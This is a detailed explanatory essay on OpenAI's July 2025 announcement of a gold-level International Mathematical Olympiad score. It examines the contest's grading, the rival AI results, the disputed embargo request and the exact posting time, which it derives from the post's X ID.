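# OpenAI's July 2025 Olympiad gold announcement and the dispute over its timing

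## The 2025 Olympiad and the sequence of announcements

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, and in recent years AI companies have also tried their models on its problems. In 2025 it took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast. On 19 July, the day the students received their medals, OpenAI researchers Alexander Wei and Noam Brown announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for a student to win gold. OpenAI had not entered the model with the IMO, and it had hired former medalists to grade the proofs.

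Much of the argument that followed was about timing. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post of 22 July, a volunteer grader complained that an AI company had announced its result within an hour of the students getting their medals. According to a Reuters report on GDN Online, the IMO had asked the companies that cooperated with it to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI answered that an IMO Board member had given it permission to publish after the closing ceremony and had asked for nothing more.

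### The contest and the people who run it

Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. Every problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* explains that students hand in written proofs, which can run to several pages. Someone has to read every script, because a proof can't be marked by checking a number against an answer key.

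That job falls to the coordinators, the IMO's official graders. vEnhance (2025), a coordinator in both years, describes the routine in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The coordinators for a problem first try to solve it themselves. Then, before seeing any student's paper, they write an internal mark scheme that sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns. The coordinators and each national team's leader read that team's scripts separately, then meet to agree the marks. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, while the coordinators try to treat all countries alike. In 2025 vEnhance worked on Problem 3, got through about a hundred scripts, and several times had to call over the problem's captain to assure a leader that the scheme really was that strict.

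The team leaders make up the Jury, the contest's final decision-making body. Norm Do of Monash University chaired it in 2025, and his Monash colleague Ivan Guo was chief coordinator, according to the university's *Monash mathematicians lead the world at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad*. The Jury chooses the medal boundaries. *IMO medal boundaries* compares its past choices with a target ratio of one gold to two silvers to three bronzes.

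The IMO Board is a separate and much smaller group. According to the IMO, it sets the Olympiad's overall direction and policies. Its president is Gregor Dolinar of Slovenia. Some members are elected, and others represent recent and upcoming host countries. The Board was still called the Advisory Board in a 2015 copy of the IMO regulations, under which it acts for the Jury between Olympiads.

For 2025, the Jury set the medal cutoffs at 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. The IMO's *Results* table lists 630 contestants from 110 countries and 72 gold medals. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported 67 golds, which is almost certainly too low, because Scientific American counted 26 students above 35 points and vEnhance mentions a 45-way tie at exactly 35, for a total of 71.

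That tie limited the Jury's options. A gold boundary of 36 would have produced only 26 golds, while a strict 1:2:3 split of the year's 321 medals would call for about 53. The Jury chose the more generous boundary of 35. OpenAI's 35 points would have been a silver score if the boundary had been 36.

### The week on the Sunshine Coast

The exams fell on 15 and 16 July, according to the programme in Australian Maths Trust's *International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025). Coordination followed on 17 and 18 July while the students went on excursions. The closing ceremony on 19 July was followed by a farewell barbecue (the closing party), and everyone left on 20 July. Former contestants held a reunion alongside the event, and their programme, *2025 International Mathematical Olympiad Alumni Reunion*, puts the final Jury meeting on the night of 18 July, the ceremony at 4 p.m. the next day and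 the party at 6 p.m. The organisers called these times approximate.

The scores were public before the ceremony. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), a news item dated 18 July, lists the UK team's marks on each problem and all three medal boundaries. So by 19 July, anyone with a set of graded proofs could work out which medal the proofs would have earned.

### How OpenAI got its result

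Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu were the core team. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that the ideas had begun to come together about six months earlier and that the push for this Olympiad lasted a couple of months. The three built on the work of many others at OpenAI. Brown gave most of the credit to Wei, whose technique had met a fair amount of scepticism inside the company. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet a fellow researcher that the team would win gold. The researcher saw no real chance of it and would gladly have taken two-to-one odds against, but thought it bad form to bet against the team.

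The system was a reasoning model, a large language model that writes out long working before answering. Developers improve such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Judging an attempt is straightforward when a program can compare the final answer with a known number, but much harder for a proof, where a single reversed inequality can invalidate several pages of otherwise sound argument. Wei said that progress on such "hard-to-verify" tasks made the team think gold might be possible.

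The result also depended on computation used while answering. Hsu told Scientific American that the team extended the model's working time from minutes to hours, and that the results of one very long internal test first convinced her that gold was within reach. Brown said in the podcast that the model also ran in parallel, with what he called a multi-agent component, but declined to go into much detail. The four-and-a-half-hour limit therefore restricted elapsed time but not total computation.

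The team chose not to work in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof. Wei's reason was that informal reasoning applies to far more of the world than formalization does, and the team wanted methods that would carry over to other subjects. People therefore had to grade the output.

On the first exam day, the team waited for the contestants to finish and for the problems to appear online. Brown recalled entering them at around 1 a.m., which, if he meant California time, was about 6 p.m. on the Sunshine Coast. He then went to bed. Hsu monitored the systems while Wei, too anxious to leave the model alone, read its partial work as it came in and checked proofs by hand. The model had one session of four and a half hours for each day's three problems, with no internet access and no tools.

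OpenAI's model solved the first five problems. The sixth asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. OpenAI spent a lot of computation on it, and the model returned "No answer". Wei and Hsu were rather pleased with this, since earlier models tended to produce a convincing but wrong proof when they couldn't solve a problem.

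OpenAI hired former IMO medalists from outside the company to grade the proofs for its official score. Three of them graded each proof, and a mark became final only when all three agreed. Five full solutions earned seven points each, for a total of 35. Nobody from the IMO took part, and a separate dispute arose over how far this grading could substitute for the IMO's own.

OpenAI posted the five proofs on GitHub. Their style is odd, and Wei called it "a little atrocious". The team had considered using ChatGPT to make them more readable, but posted the originals for transparency.

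### What Wei and Brown announced

Both researchers posted their news in threads on X, and the blog post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces most of what they wrote. Wei described the result as a "longstanding grand challenge in AI" and said the model had the same two sessions as the students, worked from the official problem statements, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. He also gave the score, explained the grading procedure and linked to the proofs.

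Wei gave two reasons for thinking the result important. First, IMO problems take much longer to solve than those in earlier tests. He estimated that a top human needs about a tenth of a minute per problem on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), one minute on the harder MATH set, ten minutes on AIME (an American high-school contest), and a hundred minutes on the IMO. Second, proofs offer no clear-cut reward to train on. To show how fast AI had advanced, he recalled that in 2021 his doctoral adviser had asked him to forecast its progress by July 2025. He had predicted a score of 30 percent on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

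Brown wrote in his thread that earlier landmark systems for Go or poker had taken years of work and could do little else, but "this isn't an IMO-specific model". He called it a reasoning model with new general-purpose techniques, and said it worked for hours, while o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, had worked for seconds. He also thought AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery.

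Outsiders had no way to test the claim of generality. Wei wrote that OpenAI would soon release GPT-5, but that it was a different system and that nothing with the same mathematical ability would be released for several months. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said "many months", Axios reported. Mathematicians can check the proofs on GitHub, but can learn little from them about how OpenAI trained the model. Brown said in a later reply that the preparation had included collecting and curating high-quality mathematical data.

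### The companies that followed

Three more companies published results over the next nine days: Google DeepMind; ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok; and Harmonic, a Californian start-up that builds AI for mathematics.

| Announced | Company and system | Result | Form of proof | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | OpenAI, unnamed experimental model | 35 points, gold level | Natural language | Three former medalists hired by OpenAI |
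| 21 July | Google DeepMind, Gemini Deep Think | 35 points, gold level | Natural language | IMO coordinators |
| 23 July | ByteDance, Seed Prover | 30 points, silver level | Lean | Lean; the IMO certified the score |
| 28 July | Harmonic, Aristotle | Gold level, no points figure | Lean | Lean |

Google DeepMind's result resembled OpenAI's most closely. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the system read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in prose within the contest's time limit. Like OpenAI's system, it solved five problems. Google was more open than OpenAI about having prepared for this particular exam. It disclosed that it had given the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on IMO problems to the model's instructions.

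The larger difference was who confirmed the score. Coordinators graded Google's proofs by the criteria they used for students, and Dolinar confirmed the 35 points, adding that the graders found the solutions clear and "most of them easy to follow". Luong and Lockhart note at the end of their announcement that the IMO checked the answers but did not validate the system or the process behind them. Dolinar told Reuters that the IMO had allowed cooperating companies to publish on Monday 21 July, a week earlier than the reported request.

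ByteDance's research team, Seed (2025), took part by official invitation and confirmed its score with the IMO before publishing it. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the system then searched for proofs over three days, so its conditions were very different from a student's. Its geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds, while Problems 3 and 4 each took the full three days and thousands of lines of formal proof. The system earned two points on Problem 1 and found a complete proof after four more days of searching, too late to count toward the certified score.

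Harmonic was the last to announce, on the date in the reported request, with a livestream on X that also launched a phone app. It claimed to be among the first with a formally verified gold-level performance. In its post *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, the company released the full proofs and argued that they needed no human checking because Lean had verified them. A technical report, *Aristotle* (The Harmonic Team, 2025), followed in October and describes a search program for Lean proofs, a component that reasons informally and proposes intermediate steps, and a dedicated geometry solver.

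### Why a gold score counted for so much

In 2024, Google DeepMind's system had scored 28 points, one short of gold, even though experts had translated the problems for it and it had run for two to three days. Publicly available models were further from gold. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human judges grade such models on the 2025 problems. The best model averaged slightly less than 40 percent, or under 17 points, below the 19 needed for bronze.

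There were reasons to interpret the medal cautiously. vEnhance found the first five problems "surprisingly accessible" and the sixth brutal, with an unusually wide gap in difficulty between them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* adds that some models already on sale did decently, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the best of those released before the contest. It treats Google's gold as the result of drawing out ability that such models already had but had not fully shown. If Problem 3 had been harder, the same systems might well have scored fewer points, though the gold boundary would probably have dropped too.

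## The case that OpenAI should have waited

Harmonic held its result until 28 July. It wrote on X that the IMO Board had asked it and the other leading AI companies that took part to wait until then, to uphold "the sanctity of the student competition". OpenAI published nine days earlier, and some critics accused it of ignoring the request. Others thought it was bad manners to publish on the day the students got their medals, even if nobody had asked OpenAI to wait. The second complaint is stronger because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew.

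### Evidence for the 28 July request

Harmonic's post is a first-hand account and gives the date. Harmonic also kept to that date to its own disadvantage, staying silent while Google and ByteDance published, so it is hard to believe that the company invented the request.

Reuters' *Google, OpenAI's AI models claim gold at global math competition* (2025) gives the same date without naming its source. Dolinar did say on the record that cooperating companies had permission to publish from 21 July. They would hardly have needed permission unless some kind of hold had been in force until then, so the remark supports the claim that a request was made, but not the particular date.

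Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a looser request and gave no date. In a post on X that Reuters quoted, he wrote that the Board had originally asked "all AI labs" to share results only after independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclamation they deserved. Harmonic wrote only of companies that participated, so the request applied to OpenAI in Hassabis's account but not in Harmonic's.

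The most specific account of how the date was set is second-hand. Mikhail Samin, a commentator on AI risk, wrote that the cooperating companies met IMO people in person on 16 July, the second exam day, and agreed to announce on 28 July or later. Samin did not claim to have been in the room and quoted an unnamed person "involved". An earlier post of his, which a commenter copied into the LessWrong discussion *openai claims imo gold medal*, credited the story to "a friend" and said the wait was until a week after the closing ceremony. That would have been Saturday 26 July, two days before the date in the other version. The two versions are roughly consistent, but the account of the meeting depends on Samin's anonymous sources.

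Whatever the companies agreed to was probably informal. A 2025 coordinator wrote in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation. A verbal understanding reached on 16 July would fit that account. The IMO did not publicise it either, at least in the part of its closing-day statement that Junyan Xu copied into a forum thread, Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025). In that part, the organisers say that invited companies had privately tested their models on the year's problems and that they expect the results to be "of great interest", but they give no release date. A day later another forum member, Jason Rute, described "a sort of embargo period" as news that had just come out.

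A company outside the arrangement could have missed the date, but Samin's unnamed source expected that OpenAI could have joined the meeting if it had contacted the IMO beforehand and offered to cooperate. On this view, OpenAI can't use ignorance of the ground rules as an excuse, because it chose not to find out what they were. The source did allow for a "major miscommunication", and whether there was one depends on OpenAI's own account of its contacts with the IMO.

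### Joseph Myers's message

The best-known criticism came from Joseph Myers, a coordinator on Problem 6 who is also active in the Lean community. He posted it on 19 July in Jiang's thread on the community's Zulip chat, just after discussing OpenAI's announcement with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General, at the closing party.

He wrote that Van Huffel was happy for him to pass on "the general sense of the Jury and Coordinators". Their view was that AI developers were being "rude and inappropriate" if they announced IMO results too close to the event, when attention should be on the human contestants. He gave an announcement before the closing party as an example. He added in parentheses a more specific standard, attributed to the coordinators alone, that companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony.

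Myers said that he could not speak for the Board or the IMO, that he had not had a chance to discuss the matter with Dolinar, and that he doubted the Board could readily meet in the next few days while its members were travelling home. He also thought, but was not certain, that OpenAI was not among the companies that had agreed to cooperate and that none of the 91 coordinators on the Sunshine Coast had assessed its proofs.

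Myers was a coordinator, so he could report his colleagues' "general sense" at first hand. His account of the Jury's view depends on van Huffel's impression and perhaps his own. The Jury had probably held its last meeting the night before, if the organisers kept to their programme, so it probably didn't discuss OpenAI's post as a body. More likely, the leaders and coordinators already had a view about AI announcements in general, and Myers and van Huffel applied it to that evening's news. Myers's message is still decent evidence of what people at the contest thought, but it isn't a ruling, and he did not present it as one.

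Other coordinators partly support Myers. The grader who wrote *IMO 2025* also wanted the students to have much more time to themselves. But vEnhance, asked by readers to comment on the AI results, congratulated the researchers and didn't complain about the timing. The closest vEnhance came to criticism was saying that comparing human and computer medals is "more distracting than helpful". vEnhance's silence about timing doesn't refute Myers, but it is a reason not to assume that all 91 coordinators agreed.

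Myers was also already angry with the industry. Two hours after his first message, he wrote that the episode illustrated a common attitude among AI companies, that they were entitled to take whatever they could get. One of his examples was that, during coordination at the contest, automated programs collecting web pages for AI companies had apparently put so much load on the score-entry system that the organisers had to take down the public live scoreboard. He did not connect OpenAI to those programs, but the disruption helps explain why the graders had so little goodwill toward an announcement on medal day.

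Three weeks earlier, on 28 June, Myers had made a separate argument for patience in the same thread, more about scrutiny than courtesy. He warned that AI teams in a hurry might publish while many of the people best placed to comment were busy at the IMO or out of contact on the way home from Australia. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, expected "possible chaos" in July, partly because nobody knew which companies would enter and which would keep quiet about a poor score.

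Events went much as Myers had feared. OpenAI published the evening before the graders were due to leave, and the first response from inside the IMO was one coordinator's forum post, full of disclaimers. The damage to scrutiny was limited, though, because OpenAI had put its proofs online and members of the forum were reading them within hours. Experts could examine the mathematics just as well a week later, but by then they had lost the chance to comment before the news coverage.

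### The students' hour and the race to be first

*IMO 2025*, by Seyoon Ragavan, makes the fullest case for the students. Ragavan is a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who represented Australia at four Olympiads, winning a gold and three bronzes, and has since trained its team. He called the AI research important and expected it to benefit mathematics, but he argued that students who had worked "tremendously hard", without the internet or immense computing power, deserved the sole limelight for much longer than an hour.

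Many contestants will never have another medal ceremony, while proofs that were correct on 19 July would still have been correct on 28 July. Waiting would have done almost no harm to mathematics, and the main thing a company stood to lose was the chance to be first. If every company waits for the same date, none loses that chance. A common date therefore protects both the students and the companies, but only if all the companies keep to it. Once one publishes, the others lose publicity by waiting, and their waiting no longer protects the students.

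The IMO itself made room for AI at the event, which weakens the strictest version of this argument. According to the closing-day statement in Jiang's thread, invited companies had shown students their latest work at a fringe event, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million competition for open-source models, was to present an update on the morning of the closing day. The organisers evidently did not think that any mention of AI would spoil the occasion, but they could fairly object to a company choosing its own moment to announce that its model had matched the gold medalists.

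Ragavan listed three effects of the early announcement, and they are worth checking one at a time.

He wrote that at a dinner straight after the closing ceremony, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to grade their model's solutions on the spot. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* also describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, "presumably so that results could be published quickly". Since two graders describe the same scene, it very likely happened. It is less clear whether OpenAI caused it. Neither grader names the company or reports that its staff mentioned OpenAI, and the announcement was at most a few hours old. The employees may have planned to catch the graders before they flew home anyway. If so, the scene reflects worse on the industry than on OpenAI. A company with staff at the party was quite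 possibly one of the cooperating companies, and it was interrupting the celebration in person.

The second effect was that competitors "rushed to announce", and the sequence of events fits this part of the argument better. Google and ByteDance both published within four days of OpenAI, though they had dealt with the IMO first and cooperating companies had permission by then. The IMO probably relented because a hold made little sense once OpenAI had published, but Dolinar gave no reason in his reported remarks. A company could still wait, as Harmonic did. By the coordinators' standard of at least a week, Google and ByteDance also published too early, whether or not the Board consented.

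Ragavan's last point was that press coverage turned to the machines when it would "likely" have gone to the students. Axios and Reuters did build their stories around the two companies, and gave the year's contestants little more than a count of gold medals. The only person either outlet named as a former contestant was Junehyuk Jung, who had competed in 2003 and was now a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. But it is doubtful that the students would otherwise have received this coverage, because technology reporters who wrote about Google and OpenAI would probably not have written about teenagers solving problems in Queensland. A delay would have helped the students somewhat by giving them nine days without competition for whatever attention the contest does attract, but it might not have led to many more articles.

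Much of Ragavan's post is relevant to OpenAI, but it isn't only about OpenAI. He referred to OpenAI as "an AI company", was disappointed in how AI companies in general had treated the Olympiad, and attacked claims of official grading, though OpenAI had never made any.

### The complaints from Google DeepMind

DeepMind had the clearest grievance, because it had the same score as OpenAI and had let the IMO grade its work, but its result was reported second. In a post of 21 July, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Hassabis noted "as an aside" that DeepMind had not published on Friday out of respect for the Board's request. He wrote that DeepMind now had permission and was pleased to have the first official gold-level grading of an AI system. Thang Luong told Axios that Google had waited for certification, instead of publishing over the weekend, out of respect for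 the students.

Neither man accused OpenAI by name in these remarks, but both implicitly criticised it for going first when they explained why Google had waited. Their explanations were also good marketing, because they presented the two-day delay as a sign of integrity and drew attention to the certificate that OpenAI lacked. Meanwhile, a rumour had spread that Google was only waiting for its public relations department to approve the news. Willison repeated it as unconfirmed, then withdrew it in light of Hassabis's statement. The evidence for Google's motive therefore comes largely from Google itself. The hold is better supported, since Harmonic, a competitor of both companies, also described it.

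Hassabis's reference to Friday, 18 July, the day before the ceremony, is weak evidence that Google showed more restraint than OpenAI, because OpenAI had not published that day either. Google differed from OpenAI by holding back over the weekend, which is how Luong described it.

Oliver Nash, who had worked on DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad attempt but had since left the company, had less at stake and made a similar point two days earlier. In another Zulip thread, Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), he recalled that the team had committed in 2024 to share nothing until the competition had finished. "After all, this is a kids event", he wrote, and companies should allow time to celebrate the students "before advertising corporate interests". His recollection shows that at least one laboratory had recognised the courtesy a year before the dispute, so the critics did not invent it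 to embarrass OpenAI. But the commitment he described ran only until the end of the competition, and OpenAI would argue that it had waited that long.

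## OpenAI's defence, and whether the request reached it

Noam Brown told critics that nobody had asked OpenAI to wait until 28 July. He said that he told an IMO official about the result before posting it, that the official asked him to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that OpenAI did so. If this is accurate, OpenAI did everything the IMO asked of it. But nearly all the evidence comes from Brown, and his descriptions of the conversation vary slightly.

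### Brown's statements in order

The earliest version appears in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, a news report from 21 July, the day Google announced its own result. Brown had written on X, "We weren't in touch with IMO", but said he had spoken to "one organizer" before the post to let him know. The organiser asked OpenAI to wait until after the closing ceremony, out of respect for the students.

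In another post, Brown said that the IMO had contacted OpenAI months earlier, offering to supply Lean versions of the problems immediately after the contest. OpenAI declined because it wasn't planning to use Lean. Brown called this "pretty irrelevant" and mentioned it only for completeness, according to a copy of the post that Junyan Xu shared in a Zulip thread, Thaman's *gdm claims gold medal* (2025).

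Brown gave a fuller account later on 21 July, after Demis Hassabis had explained why DeepMind waited. Simon Willison's blog quotes both posts. Brown now called the official "an IMO board member" and said the IMO's email had come about two months earlier. He added, "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that."

OpenAI repeated its case in interviews. Brown told TechCrunch (2025) that the company had contacted the IMO after learning its score, and that the IMO had told it to wait until after the award ceremony (Friday night in California). He also said OpenAI hadn't known that the IMO was running a natural-language test with Google. Reuters reported that OpenAI said it had a board member's permission to publish after the ceremony.

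### How well the versions fit together

Some of the differences are probably loose wording. Brown could reasonably call a Board member an organiser, and one person could easily be both, since the Board includes representatives of host countries.

The official's rank helps OpenAI, because a Board member's word carries more weight than a local volunteer's. But Harmonic and Hassabis both said that the request to hold results came from the Board, so a Board member was more likely than most people to know about it. If he did know, it is odd that he asked Brown for so much less. Perhaps he thought the date applied only to companies working with the IMO, or felt that he couldn't demand more of a company that was merely notifying him. He may also have said more than Brown took in.

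"Permission" is a stronger word than "request". Someone who asks a company to wait until a ceremony ends has more or less accepted that it will publish afterwards, but hasn't necessarily approved of it, still less on behalf of the whole IMO. "Permission" is also Reuters's paraphrase, so the word may be the reporter's and not OpenAI's. The distinction matters much more for any claim by OpenAI that the IMO consented than for the narrower claim that OpenAI complied with the only request it received.

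The timing of the conversation is more awkward for OpenAI. Students sat the second paper on 16 July, and OpenAI's model then needed several hours for the problems, so the company can't have known its full score before late that night, Australian time. If Mikhail Samin's account is right, the cooperating companies had already settled on 28 July by then, and Brown might have learned the date by asking the official what the other companies were doing. He doesn't mention asking in any of his statements. His phrase "to let him know" suggests that he was telling the official about a decision rather than seeking advice on it.

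"We weren't in touch with IMO" is the hardest statement to reconcile with the others, because OpenAI had received an email from the IMO and turned down the offer in it. Brown presumably meant that there was no continuing contact about the contest. He volunteered that the email existed, but it is more relevant than he allowed, because from about May OpenAI knew that the IMO was making some kind of arrangement for AI companies and knew whom to write to.

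### The invitation OpenAI declined

Brown's team would have had little use for an offer of problems in Lean, and the offer came at about the time the team was starting its final push. Sheryl Hsu recalled on Sequoia Capital's podcast that even a month or two before the contest, the model seemed to need quite a bit of improvement. With the model in that state, the team had little reason to sign up for an official test.

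Google's relationship with the IMO was much closer than OpenAI's. Thang Luong told TechCrunch that Google had been working with the organisers since the previous year. Xu took Google's result as proof that a company could cooperate without using Lean, and wrote that it was unclear why OpenAI hadn't cooperated.

Brown said nobody had approached OpenAI about a natural-language option. That is compatible with Google having one, because the IMO had dealt privately with a selection of invited companies. OpenAI could easily have declined the Lean offer and heard nothing about any alternative.

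Even people close to the IMO didn't know what it was offering. On 28 June, about a month after the email to OpenAI, Joseph Myers wrote in Jiang's thread on the 2025 contest that he was not aware of any plan to produce a single standard Lean version of the problems. Kevin Buzzard wrote that he had emailed the organisers "quite some time ago" to suggest an official translation but had not heard back. These remarks make it more believable that OpenAI didn't know about Google's test. They don't cast much doubt on Brown's account of the email, since the IMO could have written to companies without telling its coordinators.

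But Myers also wrote, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, that developers who wanted an independent assessment of natural-language proofs "should have been talking to the IMO organizers some time ago", because the IMO keeps its mark schemes private. They could then have arranged for coordinators to mark the proofs after finishing with the students' scripts. Myers posted this advice on a forum for Lean users, and OpenAI may never have seen it. The advice is fairly obvious, though, and Brown's complaint that nobody approached OpenAI doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't approach the IMO.

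### Did the request reach OpenAI?

The request probably did not reach OpenAI. Brown's denial was specific and public, and an IMO official who knew it was false could have contradicted it. The IMO did not respond to TechCrunch's request for comment. Its president, Gregor Dolinar, spoke to Reuters for the article that carried OpenAI's claim of permission, but his reported remarks concerned only the cooperating companies. This silence is weak evidence in Brown's favour, because the IMO may not have wanted to prolong the quarrel. Harmonic and Reuters provide better evidence, since both described a request to participating companies only.

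Hassabis's phrase "all AI labs" suggests that the request did reach OpenAI. He was well placed to know what the Board had asked of Google, but not necessarily who else it had contacted.

Samin went further in his earlier post, which he credited to a friend, writing that the organisers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce its results immediately after the Olympiad. If that were true in the sense he intended, Brown's denial would be false. But the unnamed person Samin quoted later, who was apparently closer to events, supposed that OpenAI had not known what ground rules the other companies had accepted. The earlier claim may well be a garbled version of the conversation Brown described, in which an official asked OpenAI to wait, but only for the ceremony.

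None of these accounts names the official or includes a confirmation from him. Myers's message about his talk with the Secretary General, Ria van Huffel, doesn't mention anyone on the Board speaking to the company. Van Huffel may not have known, or Myers may have left it out. The official could remove most of the doubt with a brief statement, but without one, the claim that the conversation happened depends on Brown's word.

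### Whether an outsider had to wait

The best argument for OpenAI doesn't depend on that conversation. In return for waiting, the cooperating companies got a score that the IMO would confirm. OpenAI got no such confirmation and did not claim the IMO's endorsement. It is hard to see how a date the IMO settled privately with other companies could oblige OpenAI to wait, especially if nobody told OpenAI about it.

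OpenAI had no public rule to consult either. *A brief perspective from an imo coordinator* noted that there were no formal regulations on AI participation, and Reuters reported that 2025 was the first year the IMO officially coordinated with AI developers. In *IMO 2025*, Seyoon Ragavan called for an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions of such tests. He severely criticised the early announcement, but his proposal is also an implicit criticism of how the 2025 tests were run.

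The organisers of another contest soon showed that such a rule needn't be complicated. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, opened in Bolivia about a week after the IMO closed, and it too had invited AI companies. According to the minutes of the IOI (2025), a member of its International Committee warned colleagues about the "immense backlash" at the IMO, which he attributed to a lack of transparency and advance notice as well as concern for the students. The committee then considered a written draft with these terms:

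- Every participating company would publish at the same time, one week after the start of the closing ceremony.
- The IOI would have to approve the results before publication, but could not unreasonably refuse.
- Companies that took part online would have to say that nobody had supervised their tests.

No one on the committee objected. The draft covered only participating companies, so a company that ran its own test on the published problems could still have announced whenever it liked. But if the IMO had published something similar before its contest, OpenAI could hardly have said it didn't know what the organisers wanted.

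Buzzard had reason to be frustrated with the organisers, who had ignored his suggestion, but he still criticised OpenAI. On 20 July he wrote in another Zulip thread, Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), that it was "quite distasteful" for OpenAI to announce so quickly when everyone else was waiting. Two other members of the forum, Jason Rute and Justin Asher, proposed that people there stop discussing OpenAI's model until the other companies had reported, out of respect for the students. Neither man was a party to the companies' arrangement, and both had far less to lose by keeping quiet than OpenAI did, but they evidently thought that a request could deserve respect from people who had never agreed to it.

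OpenAI's critics still have to show that it should have known about the request. Samin's source thought that the company could have learned the ground rules by asking, and sending an email would certainly have taken almost no effort. But an email might not have worked, because Buzzard's experience suggests that the organisers didn't answer everyone. OpenAI can also reply that Brown spoke to an official, and that someone who gets a clear answer from an official has no duty to look for a stricter one.

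By Brown's own account, the official said he wanted OpenAI to wait out of respect for the students, and that reason weakens this reply. Even without knowing about 28 July, OpenAI could have seen that posting on the evening of the ceremony would satisfy the wording of the request but do little for its purpose.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thought that OpenAI had not broken any agreement or gone back on its word, and that strictly speaking it owed the IMO and the students nothing. Unlike Ragavan, he presumed that the announcement had on balance brought the students more attention. But he thought OpenAI had failed in a meaningful way to honour the competition and its process, had denied outsiders a proper chance to verify the result, and should have known that it was doing so. He was somewhat more forgiving because the result was a small team's last-minute effort.

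That last allowance seems generous, since the three researchers worked for a large company that could have found someone to write to the IMO. The rest of the verdict fits the evidence fairly well if "should have known" means that OpenAI should have expected a medal-day announcement to offend people. There is no good evidence that anyone had told OpenAI about 28 July.

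## What the record shows about the hour and the grading

Noam Brown's defence depends on OpenAI having waited until the closing ceremony ended. Ars Technica, an American technology news site, reported that it hadn't. The evidence favours Brown, though OpenAI may have posted only minutes after the ceremony ended. X encodes the time of each post in its ID number, so anyone can work out when OpenAI posted, but it is harder to establish when the ceremony ended.

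### When OpenAI posted

The first post in Alexander Wei's thread has the number 1946477742855532918, which appears in a link in Jiang's forum discussion. According to Wikipedia's article *Snowflake ID*, the last 22 binary digits of such a number identify the machine that issued it and distinguish posts from the same millisecond. The digits before them give the number of milliseconds since a starting point in November 2010.

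Dividing the number by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder removes those last 22 digits. Adding 1,288,834,974,657, the starting point in milliseconds since the beginning of 1970, gives a standard computer timestamp:

- 1,946,477,742,855,532,918 ÷ 4,194,304 = 464,076,457,704 (remainder dropped)
- 464,076,457,704 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,752,911,432,361

That many milliseconds after the start of 1970 is 07:50:32 UTC on 19 July 2025. Queensland is ten hours ahead of UTC, and California is seven hours behind it in summer.

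| Event | Queensland | California |
|---|---|---|
| Planned start of the closing ceremony | Saturday 16:00 | Friday 23:00 |
| Wei's first post | Saturday 17:50 | Saturday 00:50 |
| Planned start of the closing party | Saturday 18:00 | Saturday 01:00 |

The two planned times come from the approximate programme in *2025 International Mathematical Olympiad Alumni Reunion*. The programme swaps the weekdays of 20 and 21 July and doesn't list an end time for the ceremony. If the party started on schedule, OpenAI published its announcement ten minutes earlier.

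Ragavan wrote in *IMO 2025* that the post came within an hour of the medals. If so, the students received their medals between 4:50 and 5:50 p.m., which is plausible for a ceremony that began at four. Kevin Buzzard put the gap at "minutes".

Neither man said when the ceremony ended. It seems unlikely that Wei posted during it, because Ragavan objected strongly to the timing and would have had a much better complaint if OpenAI had published before it ended. But with 321 medals to hand out, and possibly speeches after them, the ceremony could easily have run late enough to overlap with Wei's post.

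The hour partly supports Brown. A Californian company seeking attention doesn't normally publish at 12:50 a.m. on a Saturday, but the timing makes sense if its staff were waiting for an event in Australia to finish.

OpenAI may also have been worried about coming second. Word of Google DeepMind's gold was already out. Jiang's thread links to another X post, whose ID number gives a posting time of 8:25 that morning in Queensland. The post showed a Chinese-language chat. According to Junyan Xu's translation, one person asked whether DeepMind had gold too and another answered yes. Nothing in the thread indicates that anyone at OpenAI had seen this, but a company that hoped to be first had good reason to publish as soon as it felt free to.

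Time zones also explain a discrepancy in the American coverage. OpenAI posted its announcement less than two hours after the award ceremony was due to start. TechCrunch placed the ceremony on Friday night and the announcement on Saturday morning, which is correct in California but can suggest that OpenAI waited overnight. Demis Hassabis may also have been going by California time when he wrote that DeepMind "didn't announce on Friday".

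### How the party became the ceremony

In the forum message that called early announcements rude, Joseph Myers gave "before the closing party" as his example of publishing too soon. OpenAI's announcement did come before the party, if the party started on time. In the same parenthesis, Myers said companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony.

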